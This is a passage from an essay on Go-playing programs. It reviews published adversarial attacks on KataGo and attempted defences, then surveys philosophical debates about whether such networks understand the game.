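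In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again on later networks, along with two others. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then they trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

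The last column of the table gives the adversary's training cost as a share of the cost of the network it attacked.

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
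| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All of these adversaries win by capturing a ring, though the rings differ in size and contents. The 467% mostly reflects how briefly the transformer had trained, so it is weak evidence in favor of transformers. Adapting the existing adversary to beat the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

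After the nine rounds, the defended network usually beat every adversary it had already faced when it played with at least 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had not been part of those rounds, using 5% of the compute spent on training the network. It won 81% of games against the defended network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also made KataGo worse at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it had started from.

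Ju and colleagues report a more encouraging result for transformers. Their two small networks played the original adversary from 24 positions that already had a ring on the board. The convolutional network lost 70% of the games and the mixed one lost 24%. However, the adversary could not adapt, and Tseng and colleagues found it fairly easy to defend against a fixed attacker.

The other measurement tested each network's forecast of who would finally own the stones in question, on a scale from −1 to +1. Forecasting 0 every time, which favours neither player, would give a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. The mixed network did better, but its error of 1.07 was still slightly worse than forecasting 0 every time.

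### The gift

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve cyclic groups. It beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. The adversary arranges the board so that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but here the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

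KataGo trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reports that switching to another version of the superko rule does not change the network's forecasts in these positions. He suspects that the network has generalised too broadly, because the choice of rule does not matter in more than 99.9% of positions and the same shape is usually harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and search corrects it more easily than mistakes about rings.

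### Is it only a gap in the training?

A natural reply is that the networks fail on rings because they were trained on very few, just as people are bad at what they haven't practised. KataGo's developer makes a version of this argument in the same comment, saying that self-play produces plenty of ordinary capturing races but very few rings, and that the network doesn't carry over enough from one to the other. Rings also vary enormously, for example in their size, the size of their eyes, the state of the group inside and the liberties of every group nearby. Even professionals who have studied ordinary capturing races all their lives find some of them difficult.

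Much of the evidence fits this argument. Adding a few positions was enough to stop the original adversary. The transformer had the same weakness despite its different architecture, which suggests that the cause is something the programs share, such as training by self-play. Distance doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since the transformer misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards.

But missing examples don't seem to fully explain the weakness, since adding them helped less than expected. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on rings for well over a year, and Wu had added positions from the December attacks. A new adversary still won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. The nine-round defence used far more such games and failed too. To a person, the rings in these attacks are hardly different from each other, and the same defence works against all of them, but the network seems to learn each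 variety largely separately.

So the shortage of examples explains well why the weakness existed in 2022, but not why it survived so much training. The attacks did come to require more computing, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* leaves open whether enough training of this kind could make finding one impractical. Most of the computing would go into producing the examples, because in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

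### KataGo in 2026

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings, eyes and liberties combine in too many ways to cover with examples, and some large ring will always be left out. He thinks people can often pick up the idea from a few examples.

AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights since KataGo switched to transformers. That is encouraging, but customers' games rarely test the cyclic-group weakness because they seldom contain a ring built on purpose. Shin Jin-seo's handicap win didn't test it either, since he planned to avoid fights in the deciding game. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against the new networks. The transformer that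 Tseng and colleagues beat was much smaller and had trained far less, so its failure isn't strong evidence about the new ones.

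## Whether the programs understand the patterns they use

KataGo beats professionals, yet an amateur who knows how can capture a ring of stones that the program evaluates as safe. Some people conclude from this that it never understood Go. Others answer that nothing could play so well without understanding something. The two sides often agree about what the program does and disagree only about whether to call it understanding. It helps to distinguish finding a pattern from understanding it.

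### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used six small pictures of 900 dots each to explain what a pattern is. A program drew five black bars in every picture by printing ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, starting with black. It also added varying amounts of random noise.

Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture a much shorter message will do: ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. For the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions gets so long that the message saves nothing. Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern whenever some description shorter than the full list exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". (Naming the six pictures A to F and sending one letter would be cheating. The system has to work for every possible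 900-dot picture, and then the names are 900 bits long too.)

By this definition, having a pattern is a matter of degree. Geometry Matters reproduces a set of increasingly noisy checkerboards by Tyler Millhouse, each 65 KB uncompressed. The first compresses to 1 KB, the next four compress to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, and the last stays at 65 KB.

The same test works for records of Go games. With about 250 legal moves to choose from, it takes roughly 8 bits to say which one a player made. AlphaGo's policy network ranked the player's move first about 55% of the time. If the sender and the receiver both have the network, one bit can say whether the player made the top-ranked move, and the sender needs the other 8 bits only when the answer is no:

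> average bits per move = 1 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.6

This saves 3.4 bits a move. The receiver also needs a copy of the network, whose 3.9 million weights take about 62 million bits at 16 bits each. The savings exceed that after about 18 million moves, and the collection AlphaGo learned from had 29.4 million positions. A more efficient code would use all the network's probabilities and encode a move with probability p in −log₂ p bits. That length is the imitation error from training, in different units, so training a network to predict moves amounts to looking for a shorter description of the games.

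So far, this pattern could reflect the habits of strong amateurs rather than Go itself. AlphaGo Zero's forecasts are better evidence about Go itself because the program never trained on human games, yet it predicted the winners of professional games clearly better than chance. It must have learned something about which positions win.

The mistakes about rings don't undermine this. Dennett counts bars with 25% noise as a real pattern, and a rule of thumb with rare exceptions is real in the same sense. But his definition doesn't require anyone to understand the pattern, or even to notice it. Image compression programs also exploit regularities in photographs, and nobody thinks they understand what the photographs show.

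### Success in new cases

One way to judge whether someone understands a pattern is to see what they can do with an unfamiliar example. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that to grasp a property is, roughly, to be able to recognise instances of it. Alan Turing made a bolder proposal about machines in 1950, that people should credit a machine with intelligence if its answers to any questions are indistinguishable from a person's.

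This approach is appealing because people already judge each other this way. A Go teacher can't look inside a pupil's head, so she watches how he plays. She sets up a position he hasn't seen, because he may have memorised the familiar ones.

In ordinary games, the programs handle new positions very well, and nearly every position after the opening is new. AlphaGo's value network had almost the same error on new positions as on the ones it had trained on. Rings and some long ladders are the main known exceptions.

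Lyre (2019) explains in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* that the classic objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many sensible ways, so in principle a machine could store a reply for each one. It would pass Turing's test by looking up answers, and hardly anyone would call that intelligence. Lyre thinks the objection works against Deep Blue but loses its force against a program that learned most of what it uses. However, the objection fits Deep Blue less well than Lyre suggests, because Deep Blue calculated its evaluations rather than looking them up in a table.

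For Go, the size of Block's table matters more than who filled it in. There are about 10^170 legal positions, so no physical machine could store an answer for each. A program that handles new boards must be using something much shorter than a list, and so it meets Dennett's test. Block shows that a program could in principle succeed without understanding, but he gives little reason to suspect that an actual Go program is a giant table.

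A more damaging question is how different the new cases have to be. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, compares AlphaGo with animals that solve puzzles. In one experiment, food hung from a perch on a string too long for a raven to haul up at once. After a few pecks, one raven pulled up a length of string, stepped on it to hold it, reached down for the next length, and continued for about 30 steps without a mistake until it had the food.

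Psychologists who credit an animal with insight usually mean that it has two abilities. It can try out actions mentally before performing them, and it has general knowledge, such as what holding and pulling do, that carries over from one situation to another. Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability because its search lets it test a move on an imaginary board and play something else if that move loses. She finds nothing in AlphaGo that corresponds to the general knowledge.

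Halina's evidence is that AlphaGo cannot adapt to small changes in the rules. Tibetan Go, for example, gives extra points to a player who holds all four corner points. A human player can adjust after a one-sentence explanation, but AlphaGo has no way to use such an explanation. Her argument covers the programs up to AlphaZero, which can learn several games but must be trained from scratch on each. KataGo is somewhat more flexible because it trains under several versions of the rules, but its developers chose those versions in advance.

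Errors can also reveal how a success came about. Halina recalls Betty, a crow in Oxford who bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Betty sometimes modified a tool and then tried to get the food with the wrong end, and researchers later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools anyway. Both findings cast doubt on the impression that she had reasoned brilliantly about hooks. KataGo's trouble with rings similarly suggests that its successes come from something narrower than knowledge of when a group is safe, though the two usually give the same answer.

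Halina counts AlphaGo's play as a high form of creativity, even without general knowledge behind it, because its shoulder hits and early corner invasions changed how people think about the game. Rules of thumb such as "the second line is the route to defeat" help people learn but may keep them from considering good moves.

### What would change if a stone moved

Much recent philosophy ties understanding to knowing what depends on what. Grimm (2014) argues in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* that understanding something means grasping actual relationships in the world, mainly causal ones, rather than a sentence about them. The relationships in Go are closer to mathematics than to physics, but Grimm's account also allows for relationships of possibility and necessity.

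The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can work on an engine he has never seen before because he can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Catherine Elgin and Daniel Wilkenfeld also hold that understanding enables people to do things that mere information does not, such as draw new inferences. Another example shows why this view is attractive. Someone who hears from a reliable friend that the Moon causes the tides knows the cause, but will probably keep asking questions because she still can't see how the Moon causes them.

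A player who understands ladders can say which single extra stone would save the chased group and which would make no difference. Anyone can get the same information from a program by changing the board and running its network again. Leela Zero, for example, becomes far less likely to continue a ladder when a breaker, a stone that would save the group, is on the board. With rings, though, a single stone that makes no real difference can drastically change KataGo's forecast.

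*Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) describes understanding as the ability to manipulate a mental representation of the thing understood. MuZero fits this version of the theory almost literally. It takes the numbers that represent a board, applies an imagined move to them, and gets the numbers for the next board. Part of the disagreement is over whether those numbers are "mental".

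Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa think philosophers make too much of the ability to respond correctly to changes. Someone who knows that a traffic light is red would have noticed if it had been green, so ordinary knowledge already involves responding to changes. Even a petrol gauge responds to changes in the tank. A program that responds correctly to a moved stone may have shown no more than this.

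A defender of the programs can point to the experiments on Leela Zero's internal numbers. Unlike a petrol gauge, which has one input and one output, Leela Zero computes an intermediate quantity that links a distant ladder breaker to the move. Overwriting that quantity changes the move's probability much as if the breaker were there, so the network represents a small part of how the move depends on the breaker.

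According to Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression*, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof in logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten a single step, he could not have continued, whereas a logician remembers a few main ideas and reconstructs the rest.

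AlphaGo's first value network was a lot like that student, because it had memorised the results of particular games. The later one was more like the logician, since it did about as well on new positions as on those it was trained on.

People have a simpler and more general way of reading ladders than Leela Zero does. Their procedure can be written in a few lines and works in every direction on a board of any size, while Leela Zero has a separate and far more complicated mechanism for each diagonal direction. Programs probably have the advantage in judging a whole board in the middle of the game. Nobody has a short description that would let a person make forecasts as good as KataGo's.

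Wilkenfeld, however, restricts his account to people, and says that AI researchers are usually trying to mimic human understanding. A computer might also compress a proof by exploiting patterns in its strings of symbols, and he doesn't want that to count as understanding logic. This worry seems reasonable for strings of symbols, but restricting understanding to people excludes KataGo regardless of how it plays.

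### Giving reasons

Linda Zagzebski links understanding to being able to explain. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can be very reliable without being able to say what they go by, and it sounds fine to say they know which chicks are male. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts her point, it would be much stranger to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain any of it.

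Like the chick sorters, KataGo makes judgments without explaining the reasons for them. It outputs probabilities, an expected score, and predictions of who will own each point and how play will continue. A human teacher would add that the white stone threatens to cut, so Black has to connect, but no part of KataGo produces that kind of explanation.

Giving reasons for its moves isn't enough to show that a program understands them, either. In 1993, Many Faces of Go could print the reason for its moves but played weakly, at 13 kyu. Language models trained on Go have recommended good moves with wrong explanations.

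A fair judgment of the networks on this point should consider how well strong human players can explain what they do. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. His standard example was that a person can pick a face out of a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. Psychologists have since collected more detailed evidence from board games.

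In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up from memory on an empty board. The middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces.

| First attempt | Master | Good amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, endgame | 8 | 7 | 4 |
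| Share correct, puzzles from master games | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Pieces in the first cluster recalled, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master didn't simply have a better memory. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found the same thing earlier, and also that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. AlphaGo's policy network similarly directs its search toward better moves.

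Chase and Simon timed the pauses between the master's placements to find out what he had remembered. He tended to put down a few related pieces quickly, pause for two seconds or more, and then put down another few. They treated the pieces in each quick burst as one familiar cluster, or "chunk". Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were of three types: chains of pawns, the standard defensive position around a castled king, and groups of pieces of one colour.

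The master recalled more chunks per position than the beginner, 7.7 against 5.3, as well as larger ones. The researchers had expected only the size to differ. He may have recalled more because he could work out where some pieces ought to stand. The study had only three players, but a later one, *Expert Chess Memory*, found the same two-second boundary, and its masters used even larger chunks.

Chase and Simon inferred the chunks from pauses because they thought the master couldn't accurately describe how he processed the board. The processing was too fast, they wrote, and "probably unavailable to conscious introspection". Dennett compares such players to fluent readers of English, who can remember a sentence about a frightened cat at a glance but not the same letters jumbled.

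The method worked less well in Go. Judith Reitman (1976), in *Skilled perception in Go*, tried it on one Go master and one beginner and found that no single pause length divided the stones into consistent chunks for either player. She also had players circle the stones that belonged together. According to Burmeister, Saito and colleagues in *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, the clusters overlapped instead of sitting side by side or inside one another. They usually contained two or three stones. Such overlap would make it harder to copy a master's shapes into a database one by one. However, circling stones relies on introspection, which Chase and Simon distrusted, and one master is weak evidence about Go players in general.

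Go players can nevertheless say a good deal about how they remember moves. Burmeister and colleagues tested three very strong amateurs, of 6 and 8 dan, by showing them the opening moves of professional games one stone at a time. The strongest player said that he made up a story as the stones appeared and remembered the moves that made sense in it. One move surprised him so much that he forgot where the previous stone had gone. Another player said that he remembered what the two opponents had been thinking. In a harder task, the players started with only the first stone and had to work out the rest. Two of them often chose several correct moves in a row without waiting for the computer to confirm them.

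Burmeister and colleagues describe earlier work which found that talking aloud slows Go players down without making them play worse, and that language plays an important part in how they choose moves. These findings count against the idea that experts only invent their reasons afterwards. Experts can explain many moves, but they often can't explain why those moves came to mind and others didn't. The American professional Michael Redmond has described being sure of a move without being able to say exactly how he knows.

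People tend to forgive a human player for being unable to explain a move. The London Review of Books (2016) praised Lee Sedol's winning move against AlphaGo as a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition". If being unable to explain a move rules out understanding it, Lee may not have understood his best-known move either. Grimm thinks that people can understand something without being able to put it into words.

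A fairer comparison is with everything a strong player can do. Lee could teach a beginner why a group with two eyes is safe, and correct the beginner's misunderstanding when the explanation failed. KataGo can't do that for any move. But we can imagine adding a reliable commentator to KataGo without changing its play, and it would be odd if that made its network understand the shapes better.

### Stones that refer to nothing

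In 1980, John Searle objected to the idea that computers understand what their symbols mean. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the book and hands back correct answers, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, since it also only shuffles symbols by their shape.

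The argument is powerful because anyone can imagine being in the room, and it works for Go as well. AlphaGo's policy network performs about 1.4 billion multiplications per position, so a clerk doing one every second without a break would need 44 years to choose a move. He could finish without learning that the numbers had anything to do with a game.

The usual answer is that the clerk is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands. Searle replied that the clerk could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He gave a similar answer to people who hoped that neural networks would understand. If a gym full of people passed symbols to each other, he said, neither the people nor the gym would understand Chinese.

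The psychologist Stevan Harnad compares a program that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains every symbol only by further symbols. He thinks that the ability to see, handle and name real objects matters at least as much for having a mind as the ability to answer questions. AlphaGo did poorly by that standard because it never handled a stone, and in Seoul Aja Huang of DeepMind placed its moves on the board.

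Lyre gives the best answer to this for Go by distinguishing two things that people call meaning. The word "tree" refers to trees, and grammar alone can't tell anyone what a tree is. A knight in chess has meaning only through how it moves and what it can do to other pieces. Go stones, like the knight, don't stand for anything outside the game, so a program that has captured their role in it may have captured all their meaning. Searle's argument is therefore much weaker against a Go program than against a translation program. Searle would presumably reply that the stones still mean nothing to the clerk following the rules.

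But Lyre also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that rules exist only within a shared practice. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates an exact copy of part of England for two minutes, where one inhabitant does exactly what an English mathematician does when he calculates. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to mean that this inhabitant isn't calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics around him. On this view, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, since it takes no part in the public practice of the game.

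Lyre calls these ideas radical, and he applies them unevenly. He says that translation programs have some indirect social grounding because members of a human community wrote the texts they learned from. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 games between human players, so by the same reasoning it should have some too, but Lyre doesn't grant it any. If he did, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, would be less grounded than the version it beat 100–0.

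The practice of Go has also changed since 2019. Professionals study with KataGo, thousands of people play against programs on public servers, and the best player in the world prepared a strategy for beating one. Programs have helped settle which corner sequences people consider sound. If understanding depends on taking part in a practice, today's programs do so to some extent, though only because people have brought them in.

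### Caring whether the rules are kept

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that understanding anything also requires "giving a damn", and that computers don't.

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains the idea with chess. A player needs everyday skills, such as recognising the pieces and telling a diagonal from a straight line. She also needs a lasting ability to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules that make it chess. If a bishop ends up on a square it couldn't have reached, she insists on correcting the error rather than just evaluating the new position, because otherwise the game is no longer chess. For Haugeland, there are pieces and moves for a player to be right or wrong about only because she holds the game to its rules.

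Ordinary code rules out illegal moves before a Go program plays one, so the program follows the rules much as a falling apple follows the law of gravity, because it cannot do otherwise. If somebody secretly moved three stones and then ran the network, it would output its move probabilities and its forecast of the result as usual.

The programs don't respond to their own failures. The frozen copy of KataGo lost game after game to the ring-capturing adversary without changing how it played. A person who had lost twenty games in the same way would be alarmed, or at least suspicious. AlphaGo did resign lost games, but DeepMind had set the threshold for resigning.

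Training does not supply what Haugeland wants, even though it has tested the network millions of times against the standard of winning and losing. That standard belongs to the people who wrote the training program. When KataGo's judgement of rings turned out to be wrong, Wu, not the program, minded and spent hours preparing positions to fix it.

Another reply is that Haugeland describes what it takes to be a player, not what it takes to understand a position. A retired professional may not care who wins a game in the park, but she can still see that the group in the corner is dead. Haugeland could answer that she cares about what "dead" means and would object if somebody counted the group as alive. That seems right about people, but it is less clear why a forecast of the group's fate would need such a commitment to embody some understanding, especially if the forecast stays correct as the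 surrounding stones change.

### Which disagreements are about facts

*Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* attributes part of the confusion in debates about AI to shifts in the meaning of borrowed words such as "intelligence". "Understanding" is another example. To tell whether a dispute is about the word or the program, one can imagine that both sides have a complete record of everything the program computes and plays, and ask whether they would still disagree.

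| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Do KataGo's new transformers still misjudge rings? | Training a new adversary against them |
| Does a Go network compare several continuations without search? | Experiments like those on Leela's chess network |
| Does skill at Go carry over to a variant such as Tibetan Go? | Training a Go network and an untrained one on it, and counting the games each needs |
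| Can only a person understand something? | No experiment |
| Does playing Go require a place in a human community? | No experiment |
| Is skill without explanation a kind of understanding? | No experiment on the program, though studies of human players show what each answer would imply |

Haugeland similarly distinguished his position from Searle's in Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He had pointed out that the language programs of early AI failed, and tried to explain why. Searle's argument was meant to hold even if such programs succeeded, so no improvement in performance could count against it, even if KataGo never misjudged a ring again.

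Dennett's view of comprehension would remove part of the dispute. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that nature is full of competence without comprehension. Termites, for example, build elaborate, well-ventilated mounds, though no termite has any idea of the plan. He thinks comprehension consists of further competences, such as noticing one's own mistakes, applying a skill to new purposes and explaining it to others, rather than being a separate ingredient that arrives later and makes competence possible. A creature can therefore have more or less of it.

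Dennett's view that understanding is made up of competences suits the Go programs, because their abilities are uneven. KataGo judges ordinary positions extremely well and has some grasp of what depends on what, but it has very little flexibility about the rules and cannot explain itself. Searle and Haugeland would object that no set of competences adds up to meaning or commitment. Anyone who agrees with Dennett can describe the program completely without deciding whether it "understands".

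The choice of word still has practical consequences, because people use "understand" to predict what someone will do. When a teacher says that a pupil understands life and death, other players expect him to cope with unfamiliar shapes, including a large ring. That expectation would be right for most strong amateurs but wrong for the KataGo of 2022. Saying that KataGo understood life and death would have encouraged people to trust it in the positions where it failed, but saying that it understood nothing would have predicted its play less accurately in almost every other position.

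## What the case shows about symbolic models

Many people took AlphaGo's success as a defeat for symbolic AI. Others replied that AlphaGo searches a tree of exact board positions, which is about as symbolic as a method can be. They were often arguing about different claims, and at least four go by the same name:

- People can write down what experts know, well enough for a program to perform like an expert.
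- Nothing can think without symbols inside it.
- Symbolic procedures, such as tree search, are useful.
- Someone could restate a trained network's knowledge as rules that people can read.

One can consistently accept one of these and reject another. For example, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues against hand-written knowledge but counts search as one of the two most important ways to use large amounts of computation.

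### Writing down what experts know

The classical Go programs relied on hand-written expertise for about forty years and never got past the level of a middling club player. This is strong evidence that no realistic team could write a set of rules good enough for whole-board judgement. The evidence doesn't apply to all of Go, since written rules solved enclosed life-and-death problems very well and KataGo uses hand-written code to read ladders.

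The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted failures of this kind since the 1960s. *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (Taylor, 2016) recounts his argument that people interpret things in a context that nobody has spelled out. For example, someone who reads that a girl caught a butterfly with a net doesn't wonder whether the butterfly was carrying the net.

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described how people acquire a skill. In their account, a chess beginner follows rules about features anyone can pick out, such as who has more pieces. With experience she notices things that depend on the rest of the position, such as a weakness on the king's side. Eventually she grasps a position at once, and the right move simply comes to her. The brothers see no reason to think that the beginner's rules still play any part.

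AlphaGo's policy network seems to illustrate this, but the brothers expected such networks to have problems, and work on Go has tested several of their reasons.

They warned that networks trained on the same cases could respond completely differently to new ones, depending on details such as the starting weights, which would leave little reason to trust any of them. Go networks turned out to be more alike than that. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo were trained separately, but they all play superbly and all misjudge the same kind of ring of stones.

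The brothers also thought that learning by association couldn't explain why experts with different experiences tend to agree. AlphaGo Zero suggests that, at least in games, they agree because they learn from the results of their moves. A move that loses a large group does so no matter who plays it, so players who learn from results will converge on many of the same moves. AlphaGo Zero never trained on a human game, yet it picked the professional's move about half the time.

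Finally, they proposed that a network should start with rules and facts, as a human learner does, and progress from there. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and no advice on how to play well.

Their point about generalisation has held up better. They retell a legend about an army network that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. It worked on the original photographs but failed on new ones, because the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the network had learned to recognise shadows. They argue that a network that gives an unexpected answer may have been grouping cases differently from people all along. To share the human idea of which cases are alike, it would have to share a good deal with the human brain, including its upbringing. KataGo's trouble with rings fits this argument well, because people see the rings in different attacks as the same thing and the network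 apparently doesn't.

A program that plays well without written advice shows that such play doesn't require it, but not that human masters play without rules. In *Mind over Machine*, even the Dreyfus brothers accept that a chess master sometimes calculates, examining sequences of moves and intuitively judging the positions they lead to. This is also a fair description of AlphaGo's search with its value network.

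### Whether the symbols have to be inside

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, made the best-known case that thinking needs symbols. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975) defines a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into structures called expressions. The machine has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates something if the machine can use it to affect that thing or to act in ways that depend on it. The machine can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process the machine can carry out.

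Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to be generally intelligent.

AlphaGo's search tree fits the definition easily, while the network is a harder case. Grid 118 in Leela Zero arguably designates a ladder breaker, because the program's choice of move depends on the breaker through that grid. But Newell and Simon also require that a symbol be able to stand for anything, that expressions last until something changes them, and that the system be able to hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions. A Go network has a fixed quantity of internal numbers, each with a fixed role, and it replaces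 them all for every new position. By this definition, the network on its own is probably not a symbol system.

The symbols in the computer that runs AlphaGo stand for weights and memory addresses, not for ladders or eyes. So although a computer is the standard example of a symbol system, running on one doesn't make AlphaGo a symbolic model of Go. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, both firm defenders of symbolic models, insisted on this distinction between levels in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that a theory of how a mind works has to describe the level at which the mind's states represent the world, and that the machinery underneath may be organised quite differently.

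Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network plays at about the level of a European professional. This weakens one of the arguments for the hypothesis. Newell and Simon counted the lack of a specific alternative as evidence for it. They wrote that other schools of psychology hadn't shown that their proposed mechanisms were enough to produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. For Go, a trained network is such a mechanism, and it is fully specified. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about general intelligence with the range of human action and the network can only play Go.

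Newell and Simon's account of search has held up very well. They argued that a program with limited time shows intelligence by choosing wisely what to try next, and that the amount of searching it does is no measure of its intelligence. They recommended building this selectivity into the part of the program that proposes moves, which in AlphaGo is the policy network. They also thought brute force had become a much less promising way to play good chess, but Deep Blue proved them wrong in 1997. AlphaGo's more selective search is closer to what they had in mind, although they didn't imagine that a neural network would propose the moves.

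### Thoughts with parts

In 1988, when neural networks were newly fashionable, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, out of parts that can change places. A network could learn to handle both thoughts, but it could just as well learn only one, so being a network doesn't explain why people always seem to have both.

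They allowed that networks might be the hardware the symbols run on. *Systematicity redux*, by the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, sums up the dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they aren't an alternative to one.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a distributed representation can have parts too. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives a general method for this, the tensor product. The method assigns a list of numbers to each item and to each role an item can play. It puts an item in a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, then adds up the results for all the items.

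In a small invented example, Black is (1, 1) and White is (1, −1). The capturer role is (1, 1) and the captured role is (1, −1).

> Black captures White = (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)
> White captures Black = (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

We can find the capturer in the first list by splitting it into the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), multiplying each pair by the capturer's numbers, adding the products and dividing by 2. The first pair gives (2 × 1 + 0 × 1) / 2 = 1, and so does the second. The answer is (1, 1), or Black. The same steps on the second list give (1, −1), or White. No single number in either list means "Black", but ordinary arithmetic can still recover the structure.

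In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still objected. He argued that although the lists encode a structure, the structure itself isn't in the network, so it can't cause anything there or explain how the network behaves.

Smolensky's method shows what a network can represent if somebody designs it to. The Go networks are more useful as evidence of what training produces without such a design. Their systematicity comes partly from built-in features, such as the shared filters and the labelling of stones as "own" and "opponent's". It also comes partly from training, since AlphaZero learned without help that a shape works the same way in every corner.

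But the networks also have gaps of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. Because Leela Zero has separate ladder mechanisms, it could have learned to read ladders in one direction and not in another. This couldn't happen to a person who reads ladders by repeating the same few steps. KataGo still lost to other varieties of ring after training against one. On this point, the evidence supports the defenders of symbols fairly well. Yet these programs beat every human player in ordinary games, which shows that a program can get far with patchy systematicity.

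*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, describes how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that a one-layer neural network can't tell whether all the lit points in a picture are connected, unless it has an impractically large number of units. Funding for neural networks collapsed soon afterwards, although the proof didn't cover networks with several layers. Whether stones connect or close into a ring is the same sort of question, but a deep network can in principle answer it, so the theorem doesn't explain KataGo's mistakes. KataGo doesn't seem to have learned a method that works for every ring.

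### How layers form general ideas

If networks don't combine explicit symbols, they need some other way to get from particular boards to general ideas. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has the most developed account of this, and his *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) starts from an old problem about abstraction. John Locke thought that people form a general idea of a triangle from the triangles they have seen. Critics asked what such an idea could look like, since it would have to fit equilateral and lopsided triangles alike.

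Buckner's answer is that the mind needs a series of transformations that make all triangles come out similar, not a picture of a general triangle. In an image-recognition network, a layer detects simple features everywhere in the picture, and a pooling step then keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position. After many rounds of this, two photographs of a chair from different angles produce similar numbers, even though they have hardly any pixels in common. Buckner calls this process "transformational abstraction" and calls the differences that the network learns to filter out "nuisance variation."

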